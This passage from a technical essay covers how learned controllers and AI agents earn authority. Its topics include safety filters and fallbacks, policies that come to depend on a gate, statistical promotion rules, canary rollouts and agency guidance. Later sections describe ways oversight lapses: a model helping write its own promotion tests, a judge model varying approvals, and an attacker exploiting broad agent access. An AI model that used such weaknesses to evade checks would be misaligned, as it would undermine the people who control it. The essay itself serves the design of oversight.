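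The agent-decided version failed under the sparse reward. The agent learned to leave everything to the existing controller, so the combination was no better than the controller alone. A likely reason is that the agent already earned 500 points whenever the path was clear, and its own proposals had no effect on the reward while the controller was acting. Gassert and Althoff fixed this with *regularisation*, here a penalty that grows with the distance between the two proposals:

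penalty = λ × |a_agent − a_controller|

With λ = 2, the agent learned even from the sparse reward and with a much smaller goal.

The version that compares Q values could learn from the sparse reward without the penalty, although its final performance was slightly lower. It also used more of the agent's actions early in training, because the Q estimates start out random. That was harmless in the simulation, where an agent about to hit the obstacle stays where it is. On a real machine, it could cause harm, because the agent would have more influence when its policy is least trained.

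Neither rule gives final authority to a deterministic controller. The comparison is one line of ordinary code, but the numbers it compares come from learned networks. Freezing those networks after training could make the choice repeatable, but nobody could check it case by case as they can check the refund rules. In a refund agent built this way, learned networks would determine when the 500-dollar limit applied. A separate gate could check the selected action, but this experiment had none. Gassert and Althoff conclude that their method is ready for a wide variety of systems, but one small simulated task is limited evidence for that.

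### Retraining after an override

In Neural Simplex, as in classical Simplex, a verified decision module outside the learned controller switches to the fallback controller when the learned controller's proposed action would take the machine out of the recoverable region. The learned controller then keeps proposing actions in shadow mode, and a training module uses them to correct it.

The module learns from an action that the machine did not carry out by simulating it for one step. It gives the action a large negative reward if the action would trigger an override, and an ordinary performance reward otherwise. The learned controller can therefore learn from a dangerous action without the machine carrying it out. The module also adds random variation to the proposals it simulates, so that training covers more possibilities.

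The retailer could copy only part of this. It could use the gate's verdict to penalise refunds that the gate would deny, without needing a simulator. To learn which permitted refunds are good choices, it would need a reliable model of how customers respond.

The original Simplex design left the learned controller switched off until a person turned it back on. Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control automatically. The decision module can simulate the learned controller for the next T steps and return control only if no step would trigger an override. Alternatively, it can wait to return control until the machine is far enough from the boundary where an override happens.

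Their simulated rover uses the distance condition. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next step would leave less than 0.41 m to an obstacle. Control returns to the learned policy only at 0.81 m, which leaves room for about five more steps at full speed. The gap between the two distances prevents rapid switching between the controllers. A badly chosen gap would not make the rover unsafe, because the module still checks every action after control returns.

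Phan and colleagues ran the rover 10,000 times with retraining switched on, and the fallback took over in 456 of those runs. They then tested the learned controller alone from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it reached its target in 865 runs and proposed an unrecoverable action in 100. After about 71,000 updates, it reached its target in 970 runs and proposed an unrecoverable action in 8, so it still needed the fallback. Three million more steps of the original training helped less, presumably because retraining concentrates on situations where the controller fails. The obstacles stayed in the same places, so the tests did not measure how well the retrained controller would do elsewhere.

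Phan and colleagues' other main test simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. The controller cannot remove excess insulin, so the fallback turns the pump off. They deliberately undertrained the learned controller. On its own, it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, but in none after retraining. During retraining, the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

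The improvement is impressive, but the researchers deliberately started with a bad controller. They also report only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers if the module updates the controller at every step while the fallback is in control. The patient was a set of linear equations, whose behavior a simulator can predict far better than a real person's blood sugar.

### A human operator as the fallback

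A robot that folds towels and packs boxes has no simple verified fallback, so *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses a human operator. The learned policy imitates demonstrations and plans 100 actions ahead. Five times a second, software compares the camera images and the first 40 planned actions with a record of successful runs. After two poor matches in a row, the operator takes control.

The policy keeps planning in the background while the operator works, and the software compares the policy's plans with the record. Control returns to the policy after two good matches in a row. This amounts to a very short shadow run that ends in automatic promotion.

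The policy must meet a stricter standard to regain control than to keep it. Tang and Zhi set both standards using expert demonstrations held out of the training data. The policy must score better than roughly the worst 5% of the experts' results on both visual and action similarity to keep control, and better than roughly the worst 30% to regain it. The software searches only the part of the record near the current stage of the task while the policy acts, but it searches the whole record while the operator acts, because the operator may have advanced the task.

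The operator's corrections then become training data, so the policy learns, as in DAgger, to imitate an expert in situations its own actions led to. With automatic switching, average success on seven tasks rose from 30.9% to 80.0% after two rounds. It reached 68.6% when the operator chose when to switch, and 56.0% when the researchers added ten full demonstrations per task instead of corrections. Automatic switching also took less of the operator's time than manual switching, with about 123 seconds of corrections per task compared with 180. Each task had only 25 test runs per method, and manual switching did better on two tasks by one run each, so the average is more informative than any single task.

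Tang and Zhi also tested the switching while the robot opened a box. In ten runs they moved the box by 5 cm. The software called the operator after every failure and returned control correctly each time. It interrupted none of ten normal runs, whereas an earlier method interrupted nine. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one movement in one task.

Ordinary code applies the thresholds, but a learned network processes the images, and the researchers rebuild the record and thresholds after every round. A good match shows that a plan resembles past successes, but it does not prove that the operator could still recover if the plan failed. The decision module in Simplex does check whether recovery would still be possible.

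### Whether a policy comes to depend on the gate

A policy that learns behind a gate may learn to rely on it. Suppose the candidate proposes to refund the 640-dollar television, the gate sends the request to a person, and the person resolves it well. If the training data credits that result to the proposed refund, the candidate learns to propose refunds on expensive orders. If the retailer later raised the limit to 1,000 dollars, the candidate would start paying such claims without a person reviewing them.

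In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents become dependent on a safety system that overrides unsafe actions. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft, then evaluated them with and without the safety system. They found that agents "sometimes" became dependent on it. The table gives average success for agents trained with one learning algorithm and one type of safety system.

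| Task | Penalty for each override in training | Success with the safety system | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The penalty worked well in three dimensions, but in two dimensions the agents still became dependent on the safety system and also did worse with it on. The random seed partly determined which agents became dependent. The docking penalty was only 0.001 per step, against a reward of 1 for docking, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of its size to later work. The most reliable agents overall trained without the safety system and were penalized for actual violations. Training this way is acceptable only where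 violations do no harm, as in a simulation.

Gadipudi and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained teams of simulated robots to cross a shared space while a safety filter corrected their actions. Robots trained with a standard learning method collided in 98% of episodes once the researchers removed the filter. The filter had turned many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the unsafe proposals got credit for safe results, as in the television example. It had also prevented near-collisions, so the robots never practiced escaping from them.

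Training a policy on the action that the system executed, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends, does not seem to be enough to stop it from proposing unsafe actions. Phan and colleagues trained pendulum controllers on the fallback's actions wherever the fallback had replaced an unsafe proposal. When tested without the fallback, these controllers proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. Controllers that were penalized for their own unsafe proposals did so in none. The fallback's actions gave the first group examples of what to do, but no signal that their original proposals were bad.

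Gadipudi and colleagues train robots on executed actions. They also create artificial near-collisions, run the filter on each, and train the robots to copy its output. Without the filter, robots that sensed only their immediate surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, but robots that received the full scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes in the most crowded setting. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, also build the safety limits into training. In a racing task, their method cut the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1% without slowing the car, though a filter that works as designed would allow none.

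The other option is to accept the policy's dependence on the filter and keep the filter in place. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) argue in *Safety Filtering While Training* that the dependence is then no problem. They found that a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing actions that the filter has to correct. Their real drone followed its path poorly with such a policy, and flew more smoothly and accurately with one trained with the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) deliberately trains the policy to "cooperate with the filter", and its design requires the same filter in training and in use.

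*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal safety filter does not lower the long-run performance a safe policy can reach. An ideal filter changes an action only if the action could make a later failure unavoidable. Every safe policy passes through it unchanged, so the best filtered policy does at least as well as the best safe policy. The filtered policy cannot do better, because every action it executes is also safe. In two simulated tasks with a small wheeled robot, a filter that simulated the fallback before each action allowed no violations, and policies trained with it matched or beat policies trained without a filter.

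The refund desk's 500-dollar limit also blocks refunds that would have been right, so it is not ideal in this sense. A candidate trained behind it can at best become as good as the limit allows. The proof also covers the policy and the filter together, so the retailer can use a dependent candidate as long as the gate stays the same. Before raising the limit, it should test the candidate on proposals that the current gate denies. These experiments all used controllers for physical or simulated machines, so they give no estimate of how often a language model would develop the same dependence.

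## How promotion from shadow mode is decided

When the shadow run ends, the retailer has to decide whether the trained model may start paying refunds. If people choose the standard for promotion after seeing the results, they can justify almost any decision. For example, if the model agreed with the rules on 94% of 10,000 requests, a manager who wants to promote it can cite that figure, and a sceptic can cite the 600 disagreements. Setting the standard before the run makes this much harder.

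### A promotion rule for the refund desk

The retailer's rule might look like this:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Version | Model version 7 with its current prompt, settings and tools; any change restarts the run |
| Hard limits | In at least 10,000 requests, no proposal to refund an order twice or to pay anyone but the buyer |
| Quality | On 200 disagreements judged blind, the candidate beats the rules by at least 3 percentage points, even at the low end of the 95% interval |
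| Coverage | At least 300 gift orders and 300 messages in Spanish |
| Approver | The head of customer service, who did not build the model |
| Way back | Staff have returned a test system to the old rules within five minutes |

If a developer fixes a fault halfway through the run, the earlier cases come from a version that nobody plans to use. The Toronto researchers were right to run a second silent trial after repairing their kidney model. Freezing a hosted model is harder because the provider controls it.

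The hard limits cover mistakes that no gain in quality would justify. The gate should block many of them anyway, but a candidate that often proposes forbidden refunds is safe only as long as the gate has no gaps.

Rolling back to the old rules needs a rehearsal because it involves more than turning off the model. Some customers will be halfway through a request, and the rules may not cover products that the shop has added since promotion. Rolling back also doesn't recover refunds that the model has already paid.

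### How many clean cases are enough

A reviewer can usually tell from the proposal itself whether it breaks a hard limit, so a shadow run can measure violations without knowing how the candidate's choices would have turned out. Suppose the candidate breaks no limit in n independent cases. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

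(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten thousand clean cases therefore support a rate below 0.03%. That sounds low, but on 20,000 requests a month it still allows for six violations a month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the retailer would need about 300,000 clean cases, or 15 months of requests.

A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the retailer would need nearly 16,000 cases to support the same 0.03% bound. The bound also assumes that the checks catch every violation, and it doubles if they catch only half.

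The coverage requirement exists because even a large sample can contain too few cases from a small group to estimate its error rate well. If 150 of the 10,000 messages were in Spanish, finding no errors in them would support only the claim that the error rate for Spanish messages is below 2%. Another two weeks of requests would bring the number to 300 and lower the bound to 1%. If only 15 requests concerned gift orders, their bound would be about 18%, and collecting 300 would take ten months. The retailer could replay old gift orders from its records, or promote the candidate for everything else and keep using the rules for gift orders.

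### Comparing quality on the disagreements

Reviewers then judge whether each choice would have succeeded in 200 of the disagreements, without knowing which choice was the candidate's.

| | Rules' choice succeeds | Rules' choice fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's choice succeeds | 110 | 58 |
| Candidate's choice fails | 30 | 2 |

The candidate succeeds in 168 cases (84%) and the rules in 140 (70%). McNemar's test asks whether a gap this large could easily arise by chance. It ignores the 112 cases in which both choices succeed or both fail, because those cannot favour either side. If the candidate and the rules were equally good, the other 88 should split roughly 44 to 44, like coin tosses. The test statistic, without a correction for small samples, is

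(58 − 30)² / (58 + 30) = 784 / 88 ≈ 8.9

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in a thousand.

The p-value doesn't show how much better the candidate is. With enough cases, even a gain that might be too small to justify a promotion would give a low p-value. On requests where the two policies disagree, the estimated gain is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 23, so the candidate clears the retailer's 3-point margin. These are only 6% of all requests, so the overall gain is about 0.8 points, or some 170 more resolved requests a month.

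McNemar's test also counts every failure equally. If most of the 58 wins save an honest customer one day of waiting, but in most of the 30 losses the retailer pays a dishonest customer 180 dollars, the retailer might prefer the rules despite the test result. It should read all 30 losses before deciding, which would take an hour or two.

### Repeated looks and clustered cases

These figures assume that the retailer looks at the data once. Suppose it tests after every 40 cases and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. With five looks, a candidate no different from the rules has about a 14% chance of appearing significantly different at some point, instead of 5%. Lowering the threshold to about 0.016 at each look brings that chance back to 5%. The result above would still pass, but a p-value of 0.03 would not.

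Testing several versions also makes it more likely that one will pass the hard limits by chance. A candidate with a true violation rate of 0.03% has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 cases without a violation. If the retailer tests ten such versions in turn, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The record of a promotion should therefore include the versions that failed.

The formulas also assume independent cases. Suppose 2,000 customers sent the 10,000 requests, and the candidate gets either all of a customer's requests right or all of them wrong. The run then contains 2,000 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to 0.15%. The correct bound probably lies between the two, but a run without violations gives no data for estimating where.

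Clustering can distort the quality comparison even more. If 28 of the candidate's 58 wins came from one faulty batch of coffee grinders, the remaining cases would split 30 to 30. The candidate would have learned something useful about one product, but it wouldn't help once the batch sold out. Reviewers can reduce the problem by sampling at most one case per customer and checking whether a few products or days account for most of the gain.

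### From advice to authority

A candidate that passes the rule moves to the next step, which for the refund desk is advising support workers. The retailer should show the suggestions to only some workers, so that it can compare their results with those of workers who don't see them. It can also include a few deliberately wrong suggestions. If workers accept most of those, their agreement with the candidate is weak evidence that its suggestions are right.

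In the canary that follows, the candidate decides 1% of requests, or 200 a month. It makes sense to randomize by customer rather than by request, so that nobody gets different treatment from one day to the next. The rules leave about 11% of requests unresolved, so a candidate that did equally well would have about 22 failures among the 200. The software could withdraw the candidate at the 36th failure. A candidate as good as the rules would rarely reach that limit, while one that failed on 20% of requests would reach it about four times in five.

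A canary of this size can catch a bad candidate, but it can't confirm a small improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.8 points, the retailer would need more than 20,000 requests handled by the candidate and as many handled by the rules. It could get a similar answer from about 280 requests on which the two disagree, by choosing at random which decision to carry out, because the candidate can only do better or worse than the rules when their decisions differ. That would take about a week if every disagreement were eligible.

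Some results arrive too late to trigger a withdrawal. A customer may dispute a payment 60 days later, and by then the candidate could have made thousands of similar mistakes. The automatic limits should therefore use quick signals, such as software errors, gate denials and complaints within a day. The retailer should wait for slower signals, such as payment disputes, before it widens the canary.

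Once the candidate controls all orders below, say, 200 dollars, the old rules can run in shadow. The log then contains results for the candidate's choices but not for the rules' alternatives, the reverse of when the candidate ran in shadow. Leaving 2% of customers with the rules maintains a direct comparison and shows that the fallback controller still works.

Demotion should be easier than promotion. Code can withdraw the candidate's authority within seconds when it crosses a limit, and a false alarm only means running under the old rules for a while. Restoring authority should require new evidence and a new approval. Otherwise, a candidate with an intermittent fault could regain authority each time the fault disappeared.

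### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes an agent that earns authority separately for each skill. At first it only observes people at work. It then writes drafts in isolation, and a person reviews all of them. At the next level, its drafts can be executed once a person approves them. At the highest level, it acts alone under monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions. A support agent could therefore answer delivery questions by itself while still drafting refusals for someone to check.

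The agent cannot promote itself. The first move, from observing to drafting, needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Each later promotion requires all of the following:

- people corrected a smaller share of its latest batch of outputs than of the batch three batches earlier;
- that share is below a fixed ceiling;
- enough of the outputs pass an automatic quality score, if a validated one exists;
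- a person has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

Demotion happens automatically, without approval, when corrections become too frequent or requests look too different from those the agent has handled before.

Under the formula as written, an agent that needed no corrections in either batch cannot be promoted, because the first condition requires improvement. An agent with a steady error rate would meet that condition by luck in many batches. The fixed ceiling is therefore the more useful test.

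Weber and Taneja recognise the more serious problem that few corrections may mean the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend monitoring the reviewers and periodically planting test cases. This matters most at the highest level, where people review only exceptions. Someone would have to keep reviewing a random sample, or the correction rate could stay low while the agent got worse.

Weber and Taneja's pilot did not test promotion or demotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with one language model writing answers and another scoring them from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.717 with plain document retrieval to 0.957 after the system organised an expert's methods and style into reference material. When the topics shifted, the score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it to 0.957. The scoring model also ranked the draft answers, so some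 of the gains may reflect its biases. They report no confidence intervals and describe the pilot as an illustration. The pilot offers some support for detecting and correcting a drop in quality, but none for the promotion thresholds.

### A language model that proposes rule changes

Promotion can also apply to the rules that constrain a learned policy. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that defends a network of connected devices. A small learned policy at each network switch chooses whether to allow suspicious traffic, flag it, copy it for inspection, slow it, drop it or quarantine it. The stronger responses create work for the central software that runs the network, and too many at once can overload it. A fixed filter replaces any response that the current rules forbid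 with the closest permitted one.

At longer intervals, a language model reads a summary of recent events and proposes changes to those rules. For example, a change might forbid quarantines while the central software has a backlog. The model cannot choose a response to traffic or alter the learned policies. Ordinary code checks the proposal's format and keeps its values within set ranges, then runs the old and new rules through the same simulated attacks. If the new rules break a hard safety limit, or worsen detection, delay or backlog by more than a set amount, the code rejects them and keeps the old ones.

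Of 25 proposals, the system accepted 11 and rejected 14, seven of them for breaking a hard limit. Accepted changes raised the detection score by 0.006 on average, while rejected ones would have lowered it by 0.028. Jamshidi and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but the system had used the same measurements to decide which proposals to accept, so a difference was almost certain. Measuring the changes on new attacks that weren't used in the decision would be a better test.

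The language model also has more influence than the text suggests. The text calls deployment deterministic, but the published algorithm also requires approval from a language model acting as a judge. The judge can only reject changes that would otherwise pass, but it may make the final decision vary between runs on the same change. A language model also designs the algorithm's simulated attacks, and if they are too easy, a bad change could pass. The retailer would have the same problem if its candidate helped write the promotion tests. A fixed set of tests that no model can edit would reduce this risk.

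The whole evaluation ran in an emulated network on one workstation. The gain in detection over a learned policy without constraints is 9.1% in the abstract but only 1.6% in the detailed results (0.785 against 0.773). The experiment is reasonable evidence that a coded gate can reject harmful rule changes in the simulated situations, but much weaker evidence that the changes the gate accepts make a real network safer.

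### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's cooling system moved from giving advice to direct control in working data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling equipment. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. DeepMind claimed a 40% cut in the cooling bill, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) repeated the figure as a cut of around 40% in cooling energy.

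Data centre operators reported that the AI system's recommendations took too much effort to carry out, and asked whether it could save as much energy if they didn't have to. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, August 2018) announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly at several sites.

Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system discards actions that it is unsure about or that would break the operators' limits. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where a local control system checks it against a separate set of limits before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a safety limit, control automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time, which returns the site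 to its ordinary rules.

Under direct control, energy used per unit of cooling improved by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months. Google had restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. This may explain why the improvement was smaller than the 40% reported for the recommendations, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

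The 30% comes from a comparison with past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could account for some of it. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to additional training data, but their graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure. Its early points may include months before direct control began, which would exaggerate the rise. Their account is good evidence that the layered design worked in service. But they describe no shadow run or written promotion rule, so outsiders have little basis for judging how Google decided that the system was ready.

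Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) later measured the savings more carefully in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, using a similar algorithm to cool a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the learned system and the existing rules. The researchers excluded data from the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The learned system used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. Engineers had tuned the existing rules beforehand, so the savings over an average building's rules might be larger.

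In the same project, the fixed rules had left many settings unchanged throughout the historical data, so models trained on it often predicted energy use without taking the proposed action into account. They still predicted the logged results well. Luo and colleagues wrote tests for this fault, such as checking whether predicted energy use changed sensibly after a half-degree increase in a temperature setting. They also favoured training data from periods when the learned system had been in control, because it had tried a wider range of actions.

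The model was retrained every day, so no single version ran for the full three-month test. The test measured a retraining procedure operating within fixed limits. Frequent retraining suits a building whose sensors drift and whose equipment gets dirty, but it weakens the evidence for any one day's model. A refund desk that retrained its model daily would have to rely on its gate to enforce the hard limits and rerun a fixed set of tests on each new version.

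*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the two building tests as field experiments, not a lasting deployment. It does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it requires a public primary source showing that the controller was not a form of predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, say their core algorithm is similar to the one used in the data centres. Whether the data-centre controller counts as reinforcement learning makes little difference to promotion, since a component trained on data chose the actions in either case.

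### What six cyber agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) advises organisations to introduce agents in phases, restrict their actions at first, and increase their access and independence gradually. It recommends using continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's scope and when to reduce it after failures. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May 2026 jointly with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026).

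The agencies would not let the agent make these decisions. Under their guidance, an agent should not be able to change its own privileges or move itself from low-risk to riskier work, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies also recommend a tested response to incidents and a way to return to a version known to behave well. Until standards mature, they would put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

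The guidance is stricter than the retailer's plan in one respect, because it recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A 20-dollar refund might qualify, but a 500-dollar one that depends on a customer's purchase history is harder to defend. It sets no sample sizes or thresholds for widening an agent's scope, so an organisation could follow its advice on phases and still promote an agent on very little evidence.

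### When the gate becomes a formality

A company with a launch date may not follow its own promotion rule. A team can lower a threshold, reclassify a violation as a technical error, or rerun the shadow period until some version passes. The agencies' guidance gives an invented example in which an organisation grants a purchasing agent broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews its permissions only when it is first deployed. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The example illustrates how a check can lapse, but it is not evidence of how often this happens.

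Pressure to promote a policy can also come from people who aren't selling it. Google's operators wanted the system to take direct control because carrying out its recommendations was too much work. Building managers expected the cooling system of Luo and colleagues to perform as well as the existing rules within a few weeks, although it produced only about 300 data points a day.

Software can enforce part of the rule. The retailer's control plane could withhold the payment credentials until it has a signed approval that names the exact version and its test results. A determined manager could still change the threshold, but doing so would leave a record. An approver whose bonus does not depend on the launch is more likely to refuse. To check whether the process has become a formality, the retailer could also submit a deliberately bad candidate, such as one that refunds every 499-dollar order,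 and see whether anyone stops it.

Companies do sometimes accept the downsides of stopping, as OpenAI did when it paused internal access to its long-running model in 2026, but that pause followed misbehaviour. Holding back a candidate that has done nothing wrong yet is probably harder, especially if the rule requires 15 months of clean cases.

People may be tempted to evade a rule that strict. The retailer can make it easier to follow by limiting the cost of each mistake. Even after ten thousand clean cases, there could still be as many as six violations a month. These would cost at most 3,000 dollars if the gate caps refunds at 500 dollars, or 300 dollars if it caps them at 50. With the lower cap, the retailer could reasonably promote the candidate after two weeks and collect the rest of the evidence while the candidate is in use.
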